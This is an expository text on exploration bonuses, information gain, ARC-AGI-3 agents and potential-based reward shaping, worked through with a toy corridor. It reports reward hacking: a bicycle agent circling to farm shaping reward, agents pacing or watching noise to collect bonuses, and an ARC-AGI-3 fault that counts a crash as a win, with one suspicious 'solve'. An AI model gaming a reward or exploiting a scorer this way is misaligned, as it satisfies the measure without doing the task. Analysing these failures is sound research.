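In the corridor with the coin-toss lamp, a trained model gives the lamp a 1/2 chance of being lit. Its squared error stays at 0.25 with further training, so the agent earns nothing by pressing the button. But suppose the model at first gives a 1/2 chance that the key will vanish when the agent enters cell 0, and after some training a 0.9 chance. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, and the agent earns ln 25, or about 3.2. This reward also stops once the model's predictions about the key stop improving.

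The program also needs to know how badly the earlier model would have predicted the latest frame. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, estimate this with a second network. The first network predicts the next observation, and ε_t is the logarithm of its mean squared error. The second network, g, looks at the current observation and action and predicts how large that logarithm was before the first network's latest update. The reward is

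r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t.

The second network estimates an average error, which reduces the effect of chance on the reward. Storing the old network and comparing it directly with the current one would be simpler, but a single old network may do well on a particular frame by chance. The agent would then get a negative reward even though it had learned something.

Hou and colleagues first tested the method, which they call Learning Progress Monitoring, on pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random picture of some digit from 2 to 9. The method's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker's method, which subtracts the predicted noise from the error, took about 400 steps and gave higher rewards for the random pictures in the meantime. A third method, which rewards observations that are unlike earlier ones in the episode,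 kept giving higher rewards for the random pictures throughout the test.

They then tested agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 states an agent could visit. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another the agent could call up a random photograph by standing still. Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most states in both, 1,434 with the pixels and 1,340 with the photographs. In the maze without noise, the method that rewards dissimilar observations reached the most, 1,276.

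The drawback of resisting noise was clearer in a test with a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each method reached. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and displayed random numbers.

| Reward for | Bins reached without noise | Bins reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
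| disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

The noise hurt learning progress least, but four of the six other methods explored more than it did when there was no noise. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and their results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

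### Counting the information

Learning progress measures what the agent has learned by its effect on predictions. *Information gain* measures it directly, as a reduction in uncertainty. If an agent gives each possible account of the world a probability p, its uncertainty is the *entropy*

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

measured in bits. Two equally likely accounts make 1 bit and four make 2 bits. The information gained from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

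Suppose the corridor agent thinks it equally likely that the lamp button toggles the lamp or tosses a coin. It presses the button once while the lamp is dark. There is a 1/4 chance that the lamp stays dark, which proves that the button tosses a coin and leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise the lamp lights up, the probability of toggling rises to 2/3, and 0.918 bits remain. On average, the press yields

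1 − (3/4 × 0.918) = 0.311 bits.

Once the agent knows that the button tosses a coin, further presses yield nothing. The agent still can't predict the next toss, but seeing the result won't teach it anything more about how the button works. It started with 1 bit of uncertainty about the button, so the expected total from all its presses is at most 1 bit. With the prediction-error bonus, it could earn 1/4 per press forever.

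Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their reward is zero when information gain is zero and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem guarantees only that a large gain brings a large reward. A large reward can still come with a small gain.

For two theories of a button, we can calculate information gain by hand. For a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, nobody can do so exactly. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, approximate it for agents that plan by imagining short routes through a learned model of the world. They start from the chain rule for information,

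I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σ_t I(w; s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}, D).

Here w stands for the unknown workings of the world, D for the agent's stored experience and s₁ to s_T for the states on an imagined route. Under the rule, each step counts only for what it adds to both the stored experience and the earlier steps of the route. If the earlier steps were ignored, a route could earn full reward at every step by visiting the same puzzling junction repeatedly.

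To estimate these terms, they train five predictors on the same experience and measure how much the predictors disagree. The reward for a step, called Conditional Information Gain, is

r_t = log(K_tt + σ²d − k_tᵀ K̃⁻¹ k_t).

K_tt is the disagreement about step t, and σ²d is an estimate of the noise across the d numbers that describe a state. The last term is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps already cover. It depends on k_t, the overlaps between this step's disagreement and those of the earlier steps, and on K̃, the matrix of overlaps among the earlier steps' disagreements, with the noise added on its diagonal.

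For example, suppose a route has two steps, each with a disagreement of 1, and the noise term is 0.1. The first step earns ln 1.1, or about 0.10. The second earns ln(1.1 − 1/1.1), or about −1.66, if it raises exactly the same question as the first, and 0.10 if it raises an unrelated one. A step on which all five predictors agree earns ln 0.1, or about −2.30.

The agent stops earning reward for unlearnable noise because the predictors' outputs converge. With enough experience of the coin-toss lamp, all five predict 1/2. Each prediction is still wrong at every toss, but all five are identical, so their disagreement is zero.

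Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with six others on twelve tasks, without rewarding any agent for solving them. Three of the tasks were grid worlds in which the agent's own actions could produce random noise. Five of the methods, including random network distillation and curiosity with inverse-model features, almost never succeeded in any of the three. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards disagreement without subtracting repetition, still succeeded, and Conditional Information Gain did better in all three. On one task without noise, a walk through a series of rooms, Conditional Information Gain had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore.

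It didn't outperform the other methods in every task. In a maze with obstructed doors and no noise, a method that seeks varied states had about twice as many successes. In an easy task with several objects to manipulate, two other methods covered all the configurations first. The researchers also tested only imagined routes of about 15 steps, and they expect problems with routes of hundreds of steps, where the calculation requires a lot of computation and errors build up.

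### Knowing how the corridor works but not how to win

An agent can learn facts about the world that don't help it win. In the original corridor, one such fact is that the third button toggles the lamp. The bonus for discovering this disappears once the agent has learned it, which is better than a bonus that lasts forever, but the bonus for learning how the key works disappears in the same way. Once the agent can predict every frame, both measures are zero everywhere, even if it has never won.

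The agent can instead keep a *belief over goals*, a list of possible goals with a probability for each, and treat the fall in this list's entropy as progress. Let the list for the corridor contain four equally likely goals:

- reach cell 5
- reach cell 5 with the key
- reach cell 5 with the lamp lit
- visit cell 0

The entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The agent updates the list with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each goal's probability by the chance of the latest verdict if that goal were the true one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the corridor that chance is always 0 or 1. If the agent reaches cell 5 and the episode continues, "reach cell 5" has probability 0 and the other three goals have probability 1/3 each.

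Suppose the agent leaves the lamp off, walks to cell 5, then to cell 0 and back to cell 5:

| Steps taken | Where the agent is | Verdict | Goals left | Entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 2, no key | – | 4 | 2 bits | – |
| 3 | cell 5, no key | no win | 3 | 1.585 bits | 0.415 bits |
| 8 | cell 0, takes the key | no win | 2 | 1 bit | 0.585 bits |
| 13 | cell 5, with the key | win or no win | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

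The agent learns the goal on the last visit whether or not it wins. A win means the goal was to bring the key. Otherwise the lamp has to be lit, and the agent can press the lamp button where it stands and win on step 14.

Under this measure, pressing the distractor, the lamp button in cell 2, correctly earns nothing, because none of the four goals could be met there. Walking also earns nothing. The agent gains 0 bits on steps 1 and 2 and 0.415 bits on step 3, so the measure can identify a useful test but doesn't show whether the agent is getting closer to one.

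Winning in thirteen steps is slow. If the agent goes to cell 0 first and then to cell 5, it meets the first, second or fourth goal within 7 steps, and it can meet the third on step 8 by lighting the lamp. Averaged over the four goals, this route takes 6 steps to win and the other takes 9.5. But if the agent wins on step 7 of the faster route, it has gained only 1 bit, because it arrived with the key and can't tell whether it needed it.

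### A goal that isn't on the list

The calculation assumes that one of the four goals is the true one. Suppose the agent is instead in the lookalike corridor from the first section, where it wins by standing in cell 4 with the lamp lit. It never wins on the 13-step tour. It rules out three goals, becomes certain that it must light the lamp in cell 5, and records a gain of the full 2 bits. On step 14 it lights the lamp there and nothing happens. Every goal on the list now has probability zero, so Bayes' rule can't rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The agent made complete progress by this measure, even though it learned only that the four goals were wrong.

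Adding "something else" to the list helps a little. With five equally likely entries, the 13-step tour leaves "light the lamp in cell 5" and "something else" at 1/2 each, so the entropy still reflects the agent's uncertainty. If lighting the lamp doesn't achieve the goal either, "something else" has probability 1 and the entropy is zero again, because the calculation treats a huge number of possible goals as a single entry.

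At the other extreme, the list could contain every possible goal. If we ignore the step counter, the corridor has 21 pictures besides the starting one, and any set of them could be the winning set. That makes 2²¹ possible goals, about 2.1 million. If all of them are equally likely, the entropy is 21 bits. Each time the agent sees a new picture, it learns whether that picture is in the winning set. This rules out half of the remaining goals, so the agent gains exactly 1 bit, and it gains nothing more from seeing the same picture again.

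The agent therefore earns one point for each new frame, which is the same as the novelty reward from the previous section. A belief over goals improves on novelty only when the agent has reason to think some goals are more likely than others. A short list of sensible goals or a language model's experience of other games can provide that reason, but either can leave out the correct goal.

### Choosing what to test in ARC-AGI-3

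*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) applies a belief over win conditions to ARC-AGI-3. While the belief's entropy is above a threshold, the agent is supposed to explore by choosing the actions that should reduce it most, and then plan. Its exploration budget is about 40% of the number of actions a human needs on the first level, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 30.

In practice, the agent asks a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to describe what is uncertain, and uses the length of the answer instead of calculating the entropy of its belief. The evidence for the 40% figure is also weak. Out of five games, the agent solved none with a budget of 0 actions, two with 1 action, one with 3, two with 5, and one with a budget that varied from 3 to 5.

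We should also be careful about the wins. ARC-AGI-3's design rules call for at least six levels in a game, but the agent "solved" ft09 with its first action, just after the software logged an error. Liew reports that a click without coordinates crashes 18 of the 25 public games and that the software counts the crash as a win. He says the agent didn't use this fault, but he hasn't established how it won ft09. The results are therefore little evidence of whether uncertainty is a good guide to exploration.

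Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, provide stronger evidence. Their agent, which uses the language model Claude Opus 4.8, keeps notes in plain English, a Python program that simulates the game, and a table of what each action did to each type of object in each context. If an effect e has occurred C(e) times in n trials and there are m possible effects, the agent estimates its probability as

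q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n).

It divides the entropy of these probabilities by its maximum, log m. The result, η, is 1 when all effects look equally likely.

ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so if the same action has different effects in what seems to be the same situation, the agent's description must be missing something. Suppose the corridor agent has pressed right ten times, moving on five presses and staying put on the other five. Then q is 1/2 for both effects and η is 1. If the agent separates the presses in cell 5 from the others, each group of five presses has only one effect, and η falls to 0.59 in both groups. The remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of trials. The agent looks for such distinctions first where nη, the total unexplained entropy, is largest. It also recommends actions with rare or conflicting effects for further testing.

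This search can discover a variable that the simulation could not represent. With the table, the agent scored 78.4% on the 25 public games and completed 160 of 183 levels, compared with 58.2% and 126 levels without it. In the games g50t and dc22, the agent without the table kept repeating familiar sequences and left important interactions untested.

The method depends on the games being deterministic. If a lamp turned on or off at random with each press, η would stay close to 1 and nη would grow with every press, so the lamp, like the noisy television, would end up at the top of the list of things to explain. Courtis and colleagues say that random environments would require significant changes. They also acknowledge that the agent sometimes investigates uncertainties "entirely irrelevant to the goal", and that often nobody can know this in advance.

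### Does better prediction win more levels?

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) separates learning how a game works from learning its goal. Its system uses the model GPT-5.6 Sol to write a Python program with two functions. One predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action, and the other decides whether a frame meets the goal. The surrounding software blocks every action until the program reproduces all the transitions the agent has seen so far. The agent must also commit to a prediction of the next frame before each action, so it can't adjust the prediction afterwards.

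At the start of a game, the goal function rejects every frame. Once the first function matches the record, Twin searches the simulated game for states worth testing. It looks for a colour that vanishes or appears, a change confined to a small area, a change to more than a quarter of the screen, or the state most different from the current one. Such visible changes mislead an agent when a designer rewards them directly, but Twin uses them only to choose which states to test, and the agent gets no reward for reaching one.

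The language model turns the best candidate into a rule, such as "the key is gone". The rule must be false for every recorded frame, since none of those frames ended the level. Twin then follows the shortest route to a state that satisfies the rule. If the level ends, Twin accepts the goal. If Twin reaches the state exactly as predicted and the level continues, it permanently excludes that candidate. If a prediction fails on the way, Twin repairs the simulation and leaves the goal undecided, because the candidate was never tested.

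On the 25 public games, Twin scored 93.3, cleared 179 of 183 levels and finished 23 games. The same model without Twin's checks, simulation and planning scored 61.1, cleared 148 levels and finished 13 games. Twin used nearly five times as many tokens per action. Twin's first proposed goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared.

Twin predicted 79.0% of the frames exactly when it took an action in a situation for the first time, and 94.8% when the situation had come up before. Skoutnev and colleagues also tested each game's final program on actions that the agent had never tried from states it had visited. The programs got 70.1% of those frames exactly right, but the figure varied widely from game to game:

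| Game | Finished | Recorded transitions reproduced | Exact on untried actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| tu93 | yes | 219 of 219 | 98.8% |
| sp80 | no | 1,001 of 1,001 | 93.9% |
| sc25 | no | 665 of 665 | 55.9% |
| g50t | yes | 570 of 570 | 48.5% |
| tr87 | yes | 156 of 156 | 48.0% |
| wa30 | yes | 712 of 713 | 9.9% |

An agent can predict well without finding the goal, and it can finish a game with a program that predicts badly. Of the 25 final programs, the second most accurate was for sp80, a game the agent didn't finish, and the least accurate was for wa30, which it did finish. Only two games were unfinished, so we can't estimate a correlation between prediction accuracy and completion.

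Twin left two games unfinished, for different reasons. In sp80, it predicted 92.3% of frames correctly during play but couldn't work out the goal of the sixth level. In sc25, a hidden countdown on the fourth level meant that Twin had to use the real game to test each idea about the right order of actions. It spent 647 of its 701 actions on that level. The same model without Twin did better on sc25 by trial and error, scoring 44.8 against Twin's 32.7.

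Exact accuracy is also a crude measure because it treats every cell on the screen alike. In the game cd82, the final program got 43.3% of the test frames wrong, but 11 cells of a progress bar accounted for 90% of the incorrect cells. A corridor program that mispredicted only the step counter would score 0%, but an agent could still use it to plan a win.

### A judge that never sees the game

Twin checks its account of the game against the game itself. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge an agent's understanding. The first version of the agent, also called Sensi, used one model call to interpret the screen and another to choose an action, and it solved two levels of ls20. The second version added a curriculum of three topics to learn in order: what each action does, how actions affect energy, and how to win.

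For each topic, one call to a language model wrote a marking scheme, and another used it to score the agent's understanding from 1 to 10. Once the score reached 8, the agent moved on to the next topic and its conclusions were treated as established facts. The second version completed the curriculum in about 32 actions but solved no levels.

The errors began when the agent compared frames, because the model often described the changes wrongly. For example, it reported that an object had moved right when the player had moved left, or took the energy display for a decorative border. The agent built its explanation on these descriptions. The judge received the topic, the marking scheme, the established facts and the agent's conclusions, but not the frames, so it could only check whether the conclusions fitted together. They did, and it gave them high scores. The false conclusions were then added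 to the established facts, which the agent used to interpret the next topic.

Arjmandi calls this a "self-consistent hallucination cascade" and attributes it to faulty perception. He proposes using ordinary code to compare pixels, training vision models on pixel art, and checking some of the judge's criteria against the real state of the game. Better perception would probably have helped here. But a judge that tests only for consistency would also approve a false theory built from accurate descriptions, so checking against the game seems more important.

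Arjmandi also claims that Sensi learned 50 to 94 times more efficiently than a system that reportedly needs 1,600 to 3,000 interactions to build a working model of a game. The comparison isn't meaningful, because Sensi's 32 actions produced a false model. The two versions of Sensi also used different language models, so we can't tell how much the curriculum contributed to the drop from two levels to none.

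### Winning for the wrong reason

Even the environment's own success signal can support a false theory. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) report that an early version of their agent cleared the first level of wa30 on the theory that the game was about "pushable boxes", then applied the same theory to the second level and failed.

In the corridor, for example, if the agent wins on step 7 with the key, the win was certain under both "reach cell 5" and "reach cell 5 with the key". Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by 1, so the agent should be as unsure about them as before. But an agent that had planned only to reach the exit may take the win as proof that the exit was the whole goal. If the next level has a key that isn't on the way, that agent will leave without it.

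Twin commits to predictions before acting, but this doesn't fully prevent the mistake. Twin accepts a goal when reaching it ends the level, so in the corridor it could accept "reach cell 5" after a win with the key. Some of the 156 goals that Twin got right at the first attempt may have worked on one level for the wrong reason. Its rule about recorded frames offers some protection, because it would exclude "reach cell 5" if the agent had ever stood there without winning.

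Wu and colleagues' early agent stored its knowledge as prose, which made errors hard to remove. It condensed 2,416 notes into 106. Along the way, it guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact from then on. Later versions wrote most of their knowledge as programs, which the agent could run against a complete log of the game. A mismatch showed the agent that the program needed correction.

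The later agents still made a serious kind of error, which Wu and colleagues found in three runs of one game. A program contained a fixed value that was right for one level, and the agent reused it in another level where it was wrong. Making the value an input that the agent had to supply again for each level solved this problem. This prevents a program from silently reusing an old measurement, but it can't correct a false goal. If the agent wrongly believes the goal is to reach the exit, looking up the exit's position again doesn't help.

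To find out why it won, the agent has to try something for which the remaining theories predict different results. After the 7-step win, it could start the next episode by walking straight to cell 5 without the key. If it doesn't need the key, it wins in 3 steps. Otherwise it has to go back for the key and wins in 13. The two goals are equally likely, so the test takes 8 steps on average, one more than the route the agent already knows. The agent gains 1 bit, and in half of the cases it saves 4 steps in every later episode, so the test is worthwhile if at least one more episode follows. But if the designer rewards the agent for every bit, it may run the test even in the last episode, when it can no longer use the answer.

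## Adding intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best

A reward for information can lead an agent to run a test whose answer it will never use, and a reward for changed frames can make it put off winning for as long as possible. Designers add such bonuses to help an agent learn, but they also change what the agent is learning to do. Researchers call the practice of adding intermediate rewards *reward shaping*, and one form of it provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

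### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In early experiments they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

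The same mistake is easy to make in the corridor. Suppose the designer knows the objective and gives the agent one point whenever d, the number of steps still needed, goes down. An agent that paces between cells 2 and 1 for 20 steps gets 10 points. The seven-step solution gets 8 points, including 1 for the outcome. The highest-scoring episode gets 14 points. In that episode, the agent wastes 12 steps going back and forth before it wins on step 19.

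### Charging for the way back

If γ = 1, the designer can make pacing worthless by taking away a point for every step in the wrong direction. With γ = 0.9, the agent still gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on each round trip, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and so counts for less.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a rule that gets the penalty exactly right. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. For a move from state s to state s', the agent then receives

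F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

on top of the environment's own reward. This is *potential-based shaping*. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change this total, because s₀ is the state where the episode starts.

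To see this in a loop, let Φ be 1 when the corridor's lamp is on and 0 when it is off, with γ = 0.9. Switching the lamp on pays 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Switching it off pays 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second reward comes a step later, so the loop is worth

0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.

The agent can't gain by waiting, either. Each step that leaves the lamp on gives a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. If the agent lights the lamp on step 1 and puts it out on step 4, the discounted bonuses add up to 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 − 0.729 = 0 again. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares such potentials to those in physics, where a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height.

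A bonus with a fixed total can still help, because of its timing. Let Φ = −d/7 in the corridor, so that the potential is −1 at the start, and set it to 0 at the end of the episode. The agent's first press then earns one of three rewards:

| First press | Steps still needed | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| left | 6 | 0.229 |
| lamp | 7 | 0.100 |
| right | 8 | −0.029 |

The agent can learn from a single press that left is better than right. With the outcome alone, it would have to win first.

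*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another explanation for this help. Many learning algorithms keep *Q-values*, which estimate the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that the learner can correct through experience.

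The ideal guess for Φ is V*(s), the best expected return from each state. In the corridor, this is 0.9^(d−1) if enough steps remain. If Φ = V*, each press in the shortest solution gives a shaped reward of 0 and any other press gives less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will win. With γ = 1, V* is the probability of success under the best play, which is why people try to estimate that probability from recorded outcomes. An agent facing a hidden objective doesn't have V*, and its designer may not have it either.

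### Why no other form is safe for an unknown goal

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a bonus of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) leaves the set of best policies unchanged for every transition function T and reward function R (*sufficiency*). They also proved that for any other bonus that depends on the state, the action and the next state, there are some T and R for which no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it (*necessity*).

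For episodes that always end, we can sketch why a bonus must be potential-based if it is never to change which behaviour is best. Suppose that from any given state, all routes to the end earn the same discounted bonus. If we define Φ(s) as minus that amount, the bonus has exactly the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s). So if a bonus isn't potential-based, there must be some state from which two routes earn bonuses that differ by some amount Δ. If the true objective gives Δ/2 more reward to the route with the smaller bonus, that route is better, but adding the bonus makes it worse by Δ/2. In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), Lidayan, Dennis and Russell follow Ng and colleagues in using a gap of Δ/2 when they extend the proof to agents that are still learning.

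The necessity half matters more when the objective is hidden. A designer who knows T and R can check whether a particular bonus changes which behaviour is best, but one who doesn't know R can't rule out that the true objective is one for which it does.

Suppose the designer thinks the key is important and gives the agent B points, once per episode, for picking it up. This is harmless in the key corridor, since the agent has to take the key anyway. In the lookalike corridor, where the agent wins in cell 4 with the lamp lit, the shortest solution takes three steps and has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Fetching the key first takes seven steps and has a return of 0.9B + 0.9⁶, or 0.9B + 0.531. If B is more than about 0.31, the detour becomes the best behaviour, although the key has nothing to do with winning there.

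Expressing the same hunch as a potential removes the problem. The potential Φ is B while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key then adds 0.9B to the reward, each step spent holding it subtracts 0.1B, and the winning step subtracts B. The discounted total of these changes is 0 in both corridors, so the shortest solution remains best in each.

The theorem doesn't imply that every other bonus changes which behaviour is best in every environment. For example, a key bonus of 0.1 would leave the best behaviour unchanged in both corridors. The online notes *Reward Shaping* call the necessity half a partial converse because its proof makes an assumption about which transitions are possible. Jenner and colleagues later proved a similar result from a weaker assumption.

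### How to lose the guarantee by accident

The sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀) only if the last potential is 0. Otherwise, shaping can change which behaviour is best, as Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In his example, an agent can end the episode in either of two states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Shaping adds γ × 1,000 to the first reward and γ × 10 to the second, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent should choose the state whose original reward is 0.

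The corridor's lamp potential can cause the same error. If the designer leaves it at 1 when the agent wins with the lamp lit, lighting the lamp and winning on step 8 is worth 0.9⁷ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.91, while the seven-step solution is worth 0.53. Setting the final potential to 0 reduces the value of the eight-step win to 0.48, so the shorter solution is best again.

Grześ applies the rule to any state where an episode stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping.

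Setting the final potential to 0 can also cancel the agent's reward for winning. In the key example with B = 1, the reward at the winning step is 1 for the outcome and −1 for the lost potential, which sum to 0. The best policy stays the same, but a learner that has just won for the first time gets no signal that the last step mattered. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) therefore keep every potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

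Their system learns its potential during training. A small vision-language model looks at pairs of images and chooses the one closer to a goal that a person has described in words, and a neural network turns these choices into potentials. The network's potentials therefore change as it learns. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had extended the theorem to changing potentials in 2012, with the rule

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t).

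When the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the same potential it used when the agent entered. Suppose the agent lights the lamp while a lit lamp has a potential of 1, and the designer then lowers that potential to 0.5. If the program subtracts only 0.5 when the lamp goes out, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent gains 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from lighting the lamp and putting it out. The agent can make such a gain whenever potentials fall. Müller and Kudenko avoid these mismatches in their stored data by recalculating all the old shaping rewards each time the network changes.

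The terms cancel in every episode even when parts of the state are hidden, whether the designer computes Φ from the true state, the screen or everything the agent has seen so far. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this fact to extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of a map.

Learning from those rewards may be harder, though. In the corridor where the screen doesn't show the key, with Φ = −d/7, pressing right in cell 3 gives a reward of 0.157 if the agent has the key and −0.014 if it doesn't. The picture is the same in both cases, so an agent without memory can't tell why the reward varies. Making Φ depend only on the picture removes this confusion, but then the potential can't show that taking the key was progress.

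### Turning curiosity into a potential

Novelty and curiosity bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. Lidayan and colleagues handle them by treating the agent's entire training history h as part of the state. They call the resulting decision problem a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP. In it, a potential can measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is:

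F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

The value of a situation can be divided into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is the return the agent could expect from its present position if it had learned nothing. The *value of information* is the extra return it can expect because of what it has learned. A picture on a noisy television adds to the agent's history but has no value of information, because the agent can't use it to get a higher return. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value of information because it leaves the agent less to search.

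Both halves of the theorem also hold for this larger problem, where the behaviour that stays optimal is a way of learning. Lidayan and colleagues tested this by training a program to be a good learner in a game with two levers. One lever gave a reward 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the program had ten pulls to discover and use the better one. They based a bonus on the number of times the program had pulled whichever lever gave a reward first. When they used this number directly as the bonus, the program learned to stick with that lever even when it was the worse one. When they used the number as a potential, the program improved faster than without a bonus and still reached the best strategy.

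Most designers just want to train an agent to act well in one environment. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a history-based potential eventually stops distorting the best policy if it has an upper limit and never decreases. Such a potential can't keep rising by a noticeable amount forever, so the advantage it can give one policy over another shrinks toward zero.

The number of different frames the agent has ever seen is a potential of this kind. In the corridor with the step counter masked, it rises to 22 and stays there. Lidayan and colleagues tested the same idea with 100 levers, only one of which gave any reward. When the potential was the number of levers tried, the agent explored more than it did without a bonus, then settled on the rewarding lever. When it got a bonus for varied choices instead, it kept going back to levers that gave no reward.

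A potential that has stopped rising can still influence the agent when episodes differ in length. If φ stays at 22 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses 2.2 points on every step, which gives it a strong reason to end the episode. In the corridor it can do that only by winning, but in another game it might jump into a pit if that also ended the episode. Subtracting 22 from the potential solves this, because the plateau is then at 0. However, the designer has to know the maximum in advance, and in a game with billions of frames the agent may never come near that maximum.

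Prediction error goes up and down, so it doesn't meet the condition as it stands. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting curiosity into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the current state, which attracts the agent to unfamiliar places. The other is the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases, which rewards the agent for improving the model. The designer can occasionally replace the fixed model and the test cases, but only between episodes.

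The coin-toss lamp is the corridor's version of a noisy television. With the ordinary prediction-error bonus and γ = 1, pressing the button 20 times earns 5 points in every episode, more than any win. After the conversion, the agent earns nothing more for accuracy once its model has learned that the lamp is a coin toss. If a lit lamp is surprising under the fixed model, the agent gains potential when the lamp lights up and loses it again when the lamp goes dark or the episode ends. Twenty presses therefore earn 0, less than the 1 point for a win.

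As Lidayan and colleagues describe it, Forbes and colleagues (2024) instead change the potential on the last step of each episode so that it cancels all the earlier bonuses. This also removes the gain from the noisy television, but the final penalty can be large. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has earned 1/4 on each of 19 presses has to lose about 16 points on the twentieth, when the outcome itself is worth only 1. Lidayan and colleagues object that cancelling makes no sense for information, which remains useful after the episode is over.

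### The same best policy, but slower learning

All these guarantees concern the policy that an agent would learn with unlimited training. A useless potential can't change that policy, but it can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time. Müller and Kudenko write that errors in their vision model's labels will only reduce the speed-up, "rather than risking to worsen the learned policy". But training always stops, and by then the agent may have learned a worse policy or none.

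Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent has 324 steps to cross a nine-by-nine grid from one corner to the opposite one. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening crosses the grid. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it.

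The researchers varied only the reward. Some agents received just the reward for reaching the goal. Others also received a reward derived from a potential, which was based on either the straight-line distance to the goal or the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. A further group received the bicycle agent's bonus, which rewarded getting closer in a straight line and did not penalise moving away. Each combination had ten runs of three million steps, and the researchers preregistered their main comparisons. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is 1 for an agent that succeeded throughout training and 0 for one that never did.

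| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bicycle-style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |

The bicycle-style bonus prevented learning in all 20 runs. Going back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and doing so repeatedly gives a discounted total of about 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The straight-line potential used the same distances but subtracted reward for moving away, and most agents trained with it learned the task.

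The shortest-path potential helped a great deal with the lava. Without shaping, agents mainly failed there because they couldn't find the opening, and this potential led them through it. The evidence that it helped is stronger for the small view (p = 0.007) than for the large one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential often pointed at the barrier and did no better than no shaping.

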